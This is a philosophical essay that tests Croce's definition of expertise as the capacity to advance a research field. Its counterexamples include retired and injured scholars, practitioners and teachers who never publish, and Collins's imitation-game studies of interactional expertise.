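# Objections to defining expertise as the capacity to advance a research field

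## The definition and how it can be tested

An expert knows far more about some subject than most people do, or does something far better. Courts, governments and patients rely on experts, but epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have not settled what exactly makes somebody one. Eder and Brössel report in *Experts*, an entry for a handbook of epistemology, that no definition is widely accepted, and they choose not to add their own.

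Philosophers in this debate agree that expertise is relative to a domain and a time. An authority on Roman law may be a novice about tax. *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann's chapter on what experts are and how laypeople can identify them, gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who was an expert in his day although he did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Philosophers also distinguish cognitive expertise, which lies in knowing, understanding and judging, from practical expertise, which lies in doing something well, such as playing the violin or repairing pipes. The distinction is not sharp, since a surgeon needs both, but most of the debate among epistemologists concerns the cognitive kind.

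Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019) proposes that an expert in a field is someone with the capacity to contribute to its progress. The definition is appealing because it captures a difference between a historian and an enthusiast who has read all her books, which is that the historian could work out something that is not yet in any book. The dispute is over whether that difference is what makes her an expert.

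### Why reputation and credentials will not do

Miranda Vilchis (2025) argues in *Expertise Explained* that recognition is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, so experts cannot be defined simply as the people whom others treat as experts. Alfred Wegener, a climate specialist, proposed early in the twentieth century that the continents had once formed a single mass and had drifted apart. Geologists mocked him, partly because he was not a geologist, but some twenty years after his death, evidence from the magnetism of old rocks showed that he was right. Andrew Wakefield had full medical credentials and published in *The Lancet*, and his peers for a time accepted him as an expert, but his research linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent.

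Wakefield is a stronger example than Wegener. Wegener was right, but a person can be right without being an expert, so a stubborn reader could call him an inspired outsider. Grundmann makes the same point with a scientific genius whom nobody has noticed yet, which is a clearer but less vivid example. Eder and Brössel also observe that if a reputation for expertise made someone an expert, it would be self-contradictory to call a person with that reputation a fake, yet people often expose such fakes.

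Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik still defend at least a partial form of the reputational view. They argue that in matters of public interest, such as vaccination, nobody has expert authority without the public's trust. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that, read literally, this makes it impossible for the public to distrust experts, because anyone who lost the public's trust would no longer be an expert. He also asks how many people would have to trust someone, and what would follow if creationists and Darwinists had equally large followings. He then reads the three more charitably, as claiming that public perception affects only experts' authority and not their expertise. He gives the example of a doctor at a neighbourhood barbecue, whose medical remarks are authoritative even though a guest who doesn't know her profession has no reason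 to treat them that way. *Expertise and Cognition*, a post on a philosophy blog, raises a political version of the worry. Without some objective ground for expertise, climate sceptics could claim expert standing alongside climate scientists, and there would be no objective basis for disputing the claim.

Credentials are harder to dismiss, because universities award doctorates, and journals accept papers, largely on the strength of a person's work and arguments. Eder and Brössel therefore treat credentials as useful indicators. But credentials can mislead. *Misplaced trust in expertise* names several people with impressive scientific careers who promoted false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, among them Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering work on the mRNA technology behind some of those vaccines. To call a credential misleading, one needs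 an idea of what it was supposed to indicate, just as one needs an idea of temperature apart from what thermometers show to call a thermometer faulty.

Croce also has a practical motive. In *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, a reply to the philosopher Christian Quast, Croce (2019) grants that a definition will not cure public distrust, but holds that it would help distinguish experts from charlatans and give a community firmer criteria for deciding whom to rely on. This hope is modest and needs to be, because knowing what an expert is does not tell a layperson which of two confident strangers is one. Grundmann rightly treats defining experts and identifying them as separate questions.

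### Two definitions

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman suggested asking what experts can do for other people, defining the expert by that function, and then working out what a person must have in her head to perform it. He gave his own definition, the novice-oriented one, in *Expertise* (2016; in print 2018). Goldman holds that a person S is an expert in a domain D if and only if S has the capacity to help other people, especially laypeople, "solve a variety of problems in D" or carry out various tasks in it when they could not do so alone. S helps them by passing on "distinctive knowledge or skills".

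Croce's rival definition is the research-based one, which he calls the research-oriented account. On this account, a person S is an expert in a subject D if and only if S has "the capacity to contribute to the epistemic progress of D". Epistemic progress is an improvement in what a community knows, understands or can settle about a subject. Croce adds that experts bring it about by "offering true answers to the questions under dispute in D". He based the definition on an earlier paper by Goldman, from 2001, in which an expert needs both a stock of true beliefs and an ability to generate new knowledge.

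The clause about true answers is very narrow if read as a strict condition. Researchers also move a field forward by finding data, designing a decisive experiment or proposing a new method, and Eder and Brössel list all of these among the achievements one could credit to an expert. Someone who refutes a popular theory without replacing it has answered one question and opened several. Croce presumably does not mean to exclude these people, and a charitable reader will take the clause to describe the usual form of a contribution, though Croce does not say so.

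Both definitions contain the phrase "if and only if", so they make the capacity both necessary and sufficient for expertise. This means that every expert has the capacity and that everyone who has it is an expert. A critic can therefore refute either definition with a single clear case, either an expert who lacks the capacity or somebody who has it but is not an expert. One such case would not refute the weaker claim that experts *typically* contribute to progress, which even Grundmann, who rejects Croce's definition, accepts as a platitude.

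### Croce's argument

Croce reaches his definition by ruling out alternatives, starting with Goldman's account of what an expert must believe. Goldman holds that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people do. (His 2001 version said "and/or", which is weaker.) A herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with experimental medicine has no false beliefs about a new cancer drug. The oncologists testing the drug probably have a few, but nobody would rather ask the herbalist about it. Having fewer false beliefs than most people is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for expertise. This leaves the requirement of having more true beliefs than most people, which Croce challenges with the case of Denny.

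Denny is a ski instructor with an exceptional memory. His brother Brett has to pass a licensing examination in physiology, with 100 multiple-choice questions that a computer draws at random from a list of 10,000. The examiners have given every candidate the list. Denny memorizes all 10,000 answers, receives screenshots of the exam from Brett, and sends back the solutions ten minutes later, with five deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. Brett passes with distinction. Denny now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has solved a problem for Brett, a layperson, but he is still not an expert in physiology.

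Denny is not an expert because he lacks understanding, a grasp of how the parts of the subject fit together. He may know, for example, that the kidneys release a certain enzyme when blood pressure falls, but he could not say what a drug that blocked the enzyme would do to a patient unless that was on the list. Croce rejects the alternative explanation that Denny's beliefs have nothing to support them. The answers come from the examiners, who are a reliable source, and Denny has no reason to doubt them, so many epistemologists would say that he *knows* each one by testimony.

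Croce therefore defines expertise by understanding instead of the number of true beliefs, so that an expert in a domain D "possesses better understanding of D than most people do". Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he measures understanding along three dimensions, and an expert surpasses most people on all of them. Breadth is the ability to fit a belief into a larger body of beliefs about the domain. Depth depends on how many propositions, and how many non-trivial inferences between them, a person's network of beliefs contains. Significance is the ability to see why a truth matters.

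"Than most people" is a low bar. Eder and Brössel point out that an educated adult does better than most of a population that includes many children, and that a bare comparison with the majority could make 49 per cent of the population experts. Croce does not object to such comparisons when he discusses Goldman's definition. He describes Emma, a young member of a closed community led by a faith healer, who reads an introductory medical textbook and learns more medicine than anybody around her. If experts exist to help laypeople, he argues, then Emma is an expert for her community, and Goldman should not also require a minimum amount of knowledge. The problem looks different on the research-based definition, because the capacity to advance medicine is itself a high bar and Emma is far from reaching it.

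With the mental side of Goldman's definition repaired, Croce objects to its functional side. In his examples, Loren, a grandmother with a vague, basic knowledge of zoology, explains to her grandson how fish breathe, and Yaos tells a friend what she has just learned in a beginners' Portuguese course. Croce argues that both have the capacity in Goldman's definition, because they can help somebody who knows less, but that neither is an expert. He calls them epistemic authorities instead, meaning people whose better position on a question gives someone else reason to rely on their word. To be an epistemic authority, a person only has to be better placed on the question than one other person.

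These cases are less secure than Denny's. Goldman required that an expert be able to help with "a variety of problems", and Loren, as described, can handle one question about gills, so Goldman's defenders could say that she does not qualify. Croce also says that neither woman is better placed than most people in her domain, which seems doubtful for Yaos, since most people know no Portuguese. This correction does not harm Croce's argument, because if Yaos surpasses most people and is still not an expert, that is another reason to think that surpassing most people is not enough to make someone an expert.

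Shyler is a stronger counterexample to Goldman's definition. She is a chemist who has published discoveries but cannot explain them to an outsider, and she deals with other people only as much as her job requires. Croce thinks her discoveries plainly make her an expert in chemistry. If so, expertise does not require the capacity to help laypeople, and Grundmann, who has no stake in Croce's alternative, agrees that experts may lack all talent for teaching. A defender of Goldman could answer that Shyler helps laypeople indirectly, because her results will one day allow somebody else to answer their questions. Croce replies that stretching "help" this far leaves no specific capacity that Shyler and Yaos share, and then little remains of the idea that experts are for novices.

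His use of the case is slightly awkward. He finds Shyler persuasive because of "the very fact that she made discoveries", which is a fact about her past, but the definition he draws from it concerns what a person is able to do. Shyler has both the discoveries and the ability, so we cannot tell from her case which of them makes her an expert.

The research-based definition classifies the examples as Croce wants. Shyler counts as an expert, as do Marie Curie and the neurobiologist Rita Levi Montalcini. Loren and Yaos do not, since neither could answer a new question in her domain. Denny does not count either, even in a revised version of the story in which he memorises algebra together with true statements about its methods, because he could recite how an algebraist goes about a proof but could not produce one.

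The definition needs one last repair, because understanding may be necessary for advancing a field, but Croce does not think it sufficient. He mentions a distinguished scholar who keeps her memory after a car accident but can no longer do research, and people who understand a subject through sheer talent but never do anything with it. They may lack the curiosity to ask a good question or the creativity to think of a possible answer, or they may give up at the first obstacle. Croce calls the missing qualities research-oriented abilities, and also includes thoroughness, courage and open-mindedness among them. The philosopher David Coady holds that great understanding proves that a person has such abilities. Croce replies that talent can produce understanding without them, which is plausible, since some brilliant students are idle.

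In his finished account, Croce defines expertise as the capacity to contribute to progress in a field. He claims that better understanding than most people have and the research abilities are "at least necessary" for that capacity, but he leaves open whether someone could have both and still be unable to advance the field. An objection to these two requirements therefore need not apply to the definition.

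### Three ways to answer a counterexample

When a definition conflicts with intuition about a particular case, a philosopher can reject the intuition, narrow the definition's scope or amend the definition, but each option has drawbacks.

A defender who denies the intuition accepts what the definition implies and says that the critic's verdict on the case was wrong. If a critic feels sure that a girl with one textbook is not a medical expert, for example, a defender of Coady's view may reply that she is one in her community. But Croce's whole case against Goldman rests on what seems evident about Denny, Loren, Yaos and Shyler, so he cannot reject many verdicts of the same kind without weakening his own.

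Grundmann argues that experts need no understanding, citing the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to very hard problems without proofs. Eder and Brössel doubt that Ramanujan lacked understanding. From the description by G. H. Hardy, his host at Cambridge, he seems to them a model of someone who grasps his subject. Even if Grundmann is right, Ramanujan would still be an expert under Croce's definition, because he plainly had the capacity to advance mathematics. Only the claim about understanding in the lower layer would be false.

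Narrowing the scope means saying that the definition was never meant to cover the case. Croce does this in his first footnote, where he limits the article to cognitive expertise and sets aside pianists, football players and magicians. A great pianist who contributes nothing to musicology is therefore not a counterexample. This limit is reasonable because he stated it before anyone had raised an objection. Drawing a limit afterwards to exclude exactly the cases that caused trouble is less defensible. If "cognitive expert" gradually comes to mean "researcher", the definition can never fail, and nobody can learn anything about experts from it.

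Croce himself amends a definition when he drops the requirement about false beliefs and replaces true beliefs with understanding. Grundmann likewise takes the truth-based definition through four versions, adding a clause for each new difficulty, before he gives it up. An amended definition has to be tested against all the old cases again, and it may turn into a different view. In his reply to Quast, Croce counts as experts both "expert practitioners", such as plumbers and doctors who reliably meet people's needs, and "expert innovators", who develop new resources and techniques. This account is wider than the one in the original article, and it no longer requires experts to have the capacity to advance a field.

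### Having a capacity

The discussion so far has relied on the word "capacity", which is easy to misread. A capacity is a disposition, an ability or tendency that a person has even while she is not exercising it. In this sense, a sleeping chemist is still able to do chemistry.

A woman who speaks fluent French spends a winter alone in a lighthouse. She can still speak French, but she has no opportunity to. Later, a dentist numbs her jaw, and for two hours she cannot speak clearly in any language. She still has the ability to speak French, but the numbness *masks* it, as philosophers say. Her brother spoke French as a small child, but he moved abroad and forgot it. Even in Paris, with nothing impeding his speech, he could not speak French. He has lost the ability and would have to learn the language again.

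We can tell the cases apart by asking what would have to change before each person spoke French. The woman in the lighthouse needs company, and at the dentist's she needs the injection to wear off. Her brother himself would have to change. Some cases fall in between, such as a person whose rusty French comes back after a week in Lyon, and the distinction is not sharp.

Research abilities work in much the same way. A chemist without a laboratory or a grant lacks the opportunity to do research, but under Croce's definition she remains an expert because it requires only that she be able to contribute. A chemist with a high fever still has the ability, but her illness masks it. Severe illness can mask an ability for decades. Eder and Brössel mention Stephen Hawking, who kept contributing to physics with technical assistance when he could no longer speak or write unaided. A chemist who has forgotten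 her chemistry has lost the ability and, if Croce is right, her expertise.

The definition has to exclude a looser sense of "capacity", in which a baby has the capacity to speak French because she could learn it. If this were enough, every bright school-leaver would already be an expert in chemistry. Croce must mean an ability that the person has already acquired, and his demand for understanding confirms this, since the school-leaver does not have that yet. But this reading leaves open how much help one may imagine before the ability stops being the person's own. Imagining a physicist's broken computer restored is clearly allowed, but imagining a laboratory, ten years of training and a better memory is too much, because with those nearly anybody could advance chemistry.

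## Scholars who have retired or lost the ability to do research

Many people who no longer do research still seem to be experts. They are counterexamples to the research-based definition only if they are experts who *cannot* advance the field, and people often stop doing research for reasons that have little to do with their abilities. Some retire, some stop reading, some lose the means to communicate, and some suffer an injury that ends their research but spares their knowledge. In each case we have to ask whether the capacity to advance the field is intact, masked or lost.

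### Retirement

Retirement alone is not a counterexample to Croce's definition, which requires only that an expert be able to contribute to research. A historian of the medieval wool trade can still read Latin, use the library and finish an article after she retires, so she remains an expert under this definition even if she does no research for the next ten years. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton knew as much about neural networks the day after he left Google in 2023 as he had the day before.

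It still sounds natural to say that the historian *was* the university's expert on wool. *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (Quast, 2018) discusses a similar phrase from the CV of a woman who had worked for four years "as an expert for gender equality" at the United Nations. She was presumably just as competent before and after, so the four years must be the time she held a role, and retirement ends a role of this kind.

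Quast, however, does not fully separate the role from the competence. He thinks an expert must be willing to serve the people who rely on her and to explain herself when they have good reason to ask, and that she can lose her expertise by refusing, even though she stays as competent as before. If so, a retired historian who returns every letter unopened may eventually stop being an expert. Croce objects with the case of a physicist he calls Ivory Tower, who is developing cameras that can detect obstacles around corners and is completely unwilling to discuss his work with anyone. It seems evident to Croce that this man is an expert in optics. The same goes for the historian, who is unhelpful but knows as much about wool as before.

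Croce's account does have trouble if the historian retires because she is bored. Nothing in the archives makes her wonder any more, and she would give up after a morning there. Croce counts curiosity and perseverance among the research-oriented abilities, so on his account she has probably lost her capacity, and with it her expertise, although she could still explain to a colleague why a charter is probably a forgery. Croce could answer that boredom only masks her curiosity, which would return if somebody showed her an unknown document, but that will be true of only some bored historians. A better answer is that curiosity leads people to use an ability but is not part of it, in which case Croce should not count it among the research-oriented abilities.

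### Research output and age

A critic may think this too generous to retired scholars because most of them are past their best as researchers. Publication records might seem able to settle the matter. For example, a study could follow a few thousand physicists through their careers and note where each one's most cited paper falls in the sequence of their papers.

If physicists did their best work at a particular stage of their careers, their most cited papers would cluster in one part of the sequence. Suppose the imagined study finds no such cluster, and a physicist's most cited paper is as likely to be her last as her first.

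Publication and citation records are limited evidence of whether scholars keep their expertise as they age. A physicist who loses the ability to do research stops producing papers, but the last one she wrote may still be her most cited. If older physicists published less, the figures would not show whether they were less able or just busy running departments. Neither publication nor citation counts measure judgement. A well-cited paper can be wrong, and a seventy-year-old referee who finds a fatal error in someone else's manuscript earns no citations for it.

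Grundmann also warns that awards and high citation rates mainly reflect past expertise. He mentions the virologist Peter Duesberg, who was famous in his field before he came to dispute that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg had published plenty of papers, and his case suggests that a researcher's judgement on an important question can fail while the reputation he earned by research remains.

### Falling behind

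Suppose a molecular biologist retired in 1995 and has read nothing in her field since, though her mind is as sharp as ever. If asked to suggest a promising experiment, she would probably propose one that a doctoral student carried out twenty years ago. She has never heard of CRISPR, a gene-editing method that has become widely used in biology since 2012.

She would need more than a new laboratory, because she would have to learn a great deal before she could contribute anything. If a few months of reading would be enough, her capacity is only rusty, and she is like someone whose French comes back after a week in Lyon. If she needs the equivalent of another doctorate, she has lost the capacity and could at best acquire it again. Grundmann similarly judges that Ptolemy would not be an expert astronomer if we brought him to the present day, although he expects that Ptolemy would eventually become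 one.

The biologist is a weak counterexample because our confidence that she is an expert fades along with her capacity to do research. The discoveries she has missed would undermine her answers to questions about current biology as well as her experiments. Croce makes a related point when he recommends that novices learn from active researchers who can also teach, since this reduces the risk of outdated information. But other definitions give the same result. If expertise means being well informed, someone who has read nothing for thirty years also risks losing it.

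A retired biologist's expertise and her capacity to advance her field may fade at different speeds. She must know the recent work in her field to avoid repeating it in her own research, but she may need only what biologists already knew in 1995 to explain how cells divide or why a certain popular belief about inheritance is false. Many of the questions outsiders ask experts are of this kind.

### Experts who cannot communicate

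Grundmann thinks the research-based definition fails for experts who can no longer collaborate with other scientists. He imagines an expert who has just lost the ability to speak and write because of a stroke but still thinks clearly about his domain, and a logician who writes proofs in a notation that nobody else can read. He concludes too quickly that these are "clear counterexamples".

What the stroke patient can still do depends on what the stroke has damaged. If it has paralysed the muscles he needs for speaking and writing, he is in much the same position as Stephen Hawking, and could report his results using a device controlled by his eyes. Because he would not have to change, the stroke masks his capacity to contribute, and the definition still counts him as an expert. If the stroke has destroyed his command of language, the device will not help him. He may still be able to form ideas,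 but he has lost the ability to communicate them.

Whether the logician can advance her field depends on why nobody can read her proofs. If she could translate them but chooses not to, or could teach her notation to a patient student, then her capacity is intact and she resembles Ivory Tower. Gottlob Frege published his new logic in 1879 in a notation of branching lines that hardly anybody else adopted, but readers could learn it, and he advanced logic more than almost anyone before him. Grundmann must mean a notation that the logician cannot explain at all, which is difficult to imagine. If she cannot even state what she has proved in ordinary symbols, it is unclear how she could tell that it is a proof.

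But suppose both people are cut off for good. Croce could then amend his definition without losing much. Contributing to a field involves working something out and getting it to other people, and he could require only the ability to do the first. An expert would be someone able to produce results that would advance the field *if they reached it*. The stroke patient and the logician would both qualify. The earlier verdicts would not change, since Shyler, the unsociable chemist, would still be an expert, and Denny, who memorised the physiology answers, still would not. The amendment does weaken the connection between experts and the community they are supposed to serve, which matters to Croce because he defines experts by their function. But a result that nobody can read may still be a result, and people in this position are very rare.

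### The scholar after the accident

This amendment does not help with a scholar who can talk well but can no longer do research. Coady's *What to Believe Now* (2012) describes such a case, which Croce retells. An outstanding scholar has published dozens of important articles when a car accident impairs her ability to do research and acquire new information but leaves her memory unharmed. If the damage is permanent, she has lost the capacity to do research, whereas the stroke patient perhaps had only an obstacle that someone could remove.

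Croce credits Coady with the case without reporting his verdict on it, but Coady's definition implies that the scholar is still an expert after her accident. According to Alexandra (2014), in a review of *What to Believe Now*, Coady holds that "being an expert is simply a matter of being well informed about a subject", by which he means having a significantly greater store of accurate information about it than most people. The scholar still has that store, so she remains an expert until too much of her information is wrong or most other people have caught up with her.

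The injured scholar is also a minor problem for Coady's view that great understanding proves a person has research-oriented abilities, because she has kept her understanding but lost those abilities. Coady could reply that her understanding is evidence only that she once had them. His definition of an expert is unaffected, because it does not mention research.

Croce uses the accident to illustrate that understanding is not enough for expertise. He writes that because the scholar can no longer keep up with her discipline, she "loses the capacity to contribute to the research in the field". He thus accepts that she no longer meets his definition of an expert. Because his definition is an "if and only if", this implies that the accident ended her expertise, but he does not comment on this or defend it.

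He is partly right about keeping up. If the scholar is an immunologist and the accident happened ten years ago, she doesn't know about a drug that came into use last year, and she can't learn about it because she can't take in new information. A patient deciding whether to take the drug should ask somebody else. In this respect she is worse off than the biologist who retired in 1995, who could still catch up by reading.

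But people fall behind slowly, whereas the accident was sudden. The next morning, her field has hardly changed, so she has almost nothing to catch up with. Yet she has already lost the capacity to advance it, because the accident also destroyed her ability to do research. She therefore stops being an expert under Croce's definition before his reason for thinking that something is wrong with her applies.

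If a hospital visitor asks her about a settled part of immunology, she will give the same answer she would have given the day before. Denny would only be reciting that answer, but Croce agrees that she keeps her understanding, which in his sense includes grasping how her beliefs are connected and why they matter. She can therefore also say what would follow if the answer were different. It is hard to see why anyone should now call her a former expert, so she is a counterexample to the definition, unlike the retired historian.

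Croce could reply that the injured immunologist is no longer an expert but is still an epistemic authority, since she is better placed than her visitors and they have good reason to rely on her word. This is consistent, and it makes the loss of the title less harsh. But Loren, the grandmother with a vague idea of how fish breathe, is also an epistemic authority for her grandson. This classification groups the immunologist with Loren and separates her from the colleagues whose answers she matches, so it leaves out something that people want to know when they look for an expert. It also fits badly with Croce's hope, in his reply to Quast, that an objective account would give a community robust criteria for deciding whom to trust.

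Croce could also argue that a scholar who can no longer do research has not entirely lost the capacity to advance her field. For example, a younger colleague might describe a planned experiment to her, and she might remember that two laboratories tried it in the 1990s and why it failed. That would save him a year, which is surely a contribution to progress. There is some truth in this argument, but Croce cannot easily make it, because he needs her as an example of someone who understands the field and cannot advance it. If giving researchers sound advice counts as advancing the field, the capacity to contribute is not very different from the capacity to judge well.

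Croce's wider account in the reply to Quast fits the scholar's case better. He recognises "novice-oriented" experts, who can help laypeople understand a domain, alongside those who provide services in it or develop new techniques. If she can still explain immunology to students, she is an expert of the first kind, although she will never innovate again. This seems right, but it does not defend the original definition, because on this account being able to advance the field is only one of several ways to be an expert.

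### Adding a date

One might avoid the problem by defining expertise relative to a time. Grundmann's definitions specify who is an expert "at time *t*", and Quast speaks of the moment of assessment. Croce's definition doesn't mention a time, but he could easily add one by saying that a person is an expert in a domain at a given time if and only if she has the capacity, at that time, to contribute to the domain's progress.

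Adding a date to the definition helps with the case of Ptolemy, who could advance astronomy in the second century but could not do so now. It also explains how a Nobel Prize from 1975 can be good evidence that someone was an expert then but weak evidence that he is one today. It does not help with the case of the injured scholar, because the amended definition still counts her as an expert before her injury but not after it, which is the result that seemed wrong.

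A date can also apply to the subject matter. We might call her an expert on *immunology as it stood in 2016*, much as a court might hear a retired engineer as an expert on the reactors of the 1970s. This description is accurate, and it lets people know not to ask her about last year's drug. It fits a definition like Coady's, because she is still well informed about the immunology of that time. The research-based definition cannot use it, because nobody can now contribute to the progress that immunologists made up to 2016.

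How quickly such a description goes out of date depends on the field. As a rough model, suppose that a fixed share *r* of the answers in a field changes each year. After *t* years, a scholar who has learned nothing new is still right about a share (1 − *r*)^*t* of what she knew. To take two invented rates, if 2 per cent of the answers change each year, about 82 per cent of hers are still right after ten years, and if 20 per cent change, about 11 per cent are. The grammar of a dead language is probably closer to the slow case. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, answers about the new virus changed even faster than 20 per cent a year.

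Knowledge within a single field also goes out of date at different rates. A virologist whose accident happened in January 2020 would have known almost nothing about Covid-19 by that summer, but she could still have explained how a vaccine works and why antibiotics do not kill viruses.

It also matters whom we compare her with. Quast points out that most fluent German speakers are experts in German while on holiday in France, and that this stops being worth saying when they get home, although their German is no worse. The injured scholar may fall behind her former colleagues within a year or two and still know far more than her neighbours when she is ninety. How far people should rely on her, and on which questions, therefore depends greatly on how fast her field moves. Croce's definition does not take this into account, because she lost the capacity to do research on the day of the accident,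 whether she studied Hittite grammar or a new virus.

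## Practitioners, teachers and others who never publish

Unlike the injured immunologist, many of the people we consult as experts have never done research, including many hospital doctors, engineers and lecturers, and some would not know how to start. Croce can set a few of them aside, because his definition covers only cognitive experts, not performers such as pianists. How much this helps him depends on how many of the people who never publish are performers.

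### Knowing and doing

In *What is an expert?*, Bruce Weinstein draws roughly the same distinction between cognitive and practical expertise, but calls them epistemic and performative. Someone has epistemic expertise in a domain if she can justify a range of claims in it well, and performative expertise if she can perform a skill well by the rules and virtues of a practice. Weinstein holds that the two are logically distinct, so a music historian may be able to justify many claims about how Bach's contemporaries held the bow and still play the violin badly. Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), adds that nobody is an expert violinist or chef without being able to play or cook, whatever she believes and understands.

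Croce can use the distinction to ignore the violinist, but Weinstein's definition of cognitive expertise does not mention progress. A lecturer who has never had an original idea may meet that definition by giving excellent justifications for the main propositions of thermodynamics. Anyone who accepts Weinstein's definition therefore has a reason to reject Croce's.

Some psychologists doubt that there is a line between cognitive expertise and skilled performance. *Expertise and Cognition* cites K. Anders Ericsson, who argued that even in highly cognitive fields people acquire expert knowledge only through a certain kind of training for performance. An art historian, for example, has practised attributing paintings much as a violinist has practised scales. But two abilities acquired in the same way can still differ in what they produce. For Grundmann, cognitive experts are people who competently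 produce judgements, which are true or false, whereas a performance of a sonata goes well or badly. By this test, many people who never do research are cognitive experts, because they spend their working day making judgements.

### The pathologist and the wine merchant

A pathologist examines stained cells from a lump under a microscope and reports whether they are cancerous. A surgeon then decides whether to operate, partly based on her report. Fileva mentions the pathologist, along with a coffee connoisseur who has to taste each batch himself, as experts who must be able to judge for themselves. Neither has to discover anything about tissue or coffee in general.

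Croce's definition requires only a capacity to advance the field, so a pathologist who has never published may still meet it. She might publish a good deal if the hospital gave her the time. A counterexample requires a pathologist who lacks that capacity. Suppose she has applied the established classification of tumours for thirty years and does so better than anyone else in the region. If she saw ten odd cases that together pointed to an unknown disease, she would describe each one accurately but never suspect a pattern. If a colleague suggested the pattern, she could not design a study to test it. It would still be strange to tell her patients that she is not an expert.

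Croce could answer that the pathologist does have the capacity. He says that Denny, the ski instructor with the memorised answers, is not an expert because his true beliefs do not give him "the capacity to answer new questions arising within a domain". The pathologist answers new questions every day, since nobody knows whether a particular lump is malignant until she has looked.

Diagnosing one patient does not advance pathology. If Croce agrees, the pathologist remains a counterexample to his definition. If he counts a diagnosis as progress, his definition requires only that an expert judge new cases correctly. That is a different and much weaker requirement than advancing the field, which is what made the definition interesting.

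Grundmann objects to Croce that some experts, such as those on the origin and quality of wine, specialise in subjects that are not sciences. This does not quite address Croce's definition, which refers to the progress of a domain. Wine tasters can make progress too, for instance by being the first to connect the flavour of grapes from a certain slope with the soil. Grundmann needs a wine expert who could not make such a discovery, such as a merchant who can taste an unlabelled red and correctly name the village it came from nine times in ten, but has nothing to add to what her teachers told her about the region.

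Her judgements of a wine's origin make a better counterexample than her judgements of its quality. Whether a wine comes from the village is a matter of fact, but a defender of Croce could say that judging quality is partly a matter of taste, and that there is less to know about it.

### The college teacher

Fileva also believes that the ability to contribute to a field is a sufficient condition for expertise "but likely not a necessary one". She says that someone who understands a subject well enough to teach it at college, but lacks "the will or creativity needed to contribute to the relevant field", may still be an expert.

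Her argument against Croce's definition must rest on teachers who lack creativity, rather than on those who simply don't want to do research. A chemist who prefers teaching and never applies for a grant can still do research, just as a fluent French speaker who dislikes conversation can still speak French. Croce can therefore agree that this chemist is an expert.

A lecturer in algebra with no creativity might follow every proof in her course, see at once where a student's argument breaks down and know which theorems fail if one drops an assumption. But given an open problem, she would have no idea what to try. She clearly differs from Denny, who could only recite in the version of his story where he memorises algebra. Yet Croce has to say that neither is an expert.

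The example of a lecturer who never publishes is more convincing if she teaches doctoral students and her colleagues bring her their proofs to check. Fileva herself points out that an undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people but is not an expert, and someone who can only just teach that undergraduate is not obviously an expert either.

A defender might reply that almost everyone has some creativity, and that small contributions require very little. The lecturer could probably work out one more example of a known kind of structure, or shorten a proof for a textbook. Croce does not specify how large a contribution an expert must be able to make. If a tiny one is enough, the lecturer qualifies, but so does a first-year doctoral student who can measure the melting point of a new compound under supervision, and few people would call that student an expert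 in chemistry. A requirement high enough to exclude the student would also exclude the lecturer.

### Talking physics without doing it

Sociologists have studied people who understand a science but cannot practise it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to carry out a practice, from interactional expertise. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) explains interactional expertise as fluency in a group's specialist language, gained by taking part in its conversations for a long time. This fluency gives a person enough understanding to make sound judgements about what the group does, but not the ability to do it.

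The word "contributory" can mislead a reader who comes to it from Croce. A competent plumber has contributory expertise in plumbing even if nobody ever learns anything new from him. Watson quotes a summary of Collins and Evans by their critics that uses the word in yet another way, describing an expert as someone who can "contribute to domain-specific conversations with one's peers". Croce requires the ability to contribute to a field's progress, which someone who can contribute to a practice or a conversation may lack.

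Collins's main example is himself. In 1972 he began interviewing the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he says that he could not do a calculation, contribute to papers or help to build the apparatus, but could talk physics fairly well with them over lunch. In one exchange in *Expertise revisited I* (2016), he asks why a detector needs power-recycling, which sends escaping laser light back into the instrument, if extra length alone would make it sensitive enough.

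Collins uses an imitation game to test whether such talk reflects real understanding. Judges compare written answers from a member of some group with answers from an outsider trying to pass as a member. In one version, blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins's explanation is that blind people live among sighted people and hear them talk about what they see, whereas few sighted people spend much time hearing blind people talk.

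Collins then played the game as the outsider. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them by email. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the time, gives the same figures.

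Collins's striking result came from a comparison with only one physicist, who may have answered in a hurry. Nobody without Collins's long immersion in the field took the test, and passing would mean little if any educated person could have answered the questions. Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with better comparisons. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions, including whether two signals that arrived a second apart could be separated. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so the maximum total was 32.

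| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Score from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 20 | 19 |

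The physicists scored Collins just below their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who averaged 2.4 points an answer, not much better than the mark for "unconvincing", so the questions were evidently hard. The social scientists with no connection to the subject could hardly tell the respondents apart. The groups were very small, and Collins ran the test on himself, but the scores are difficult to explain if he was only good at jargon.

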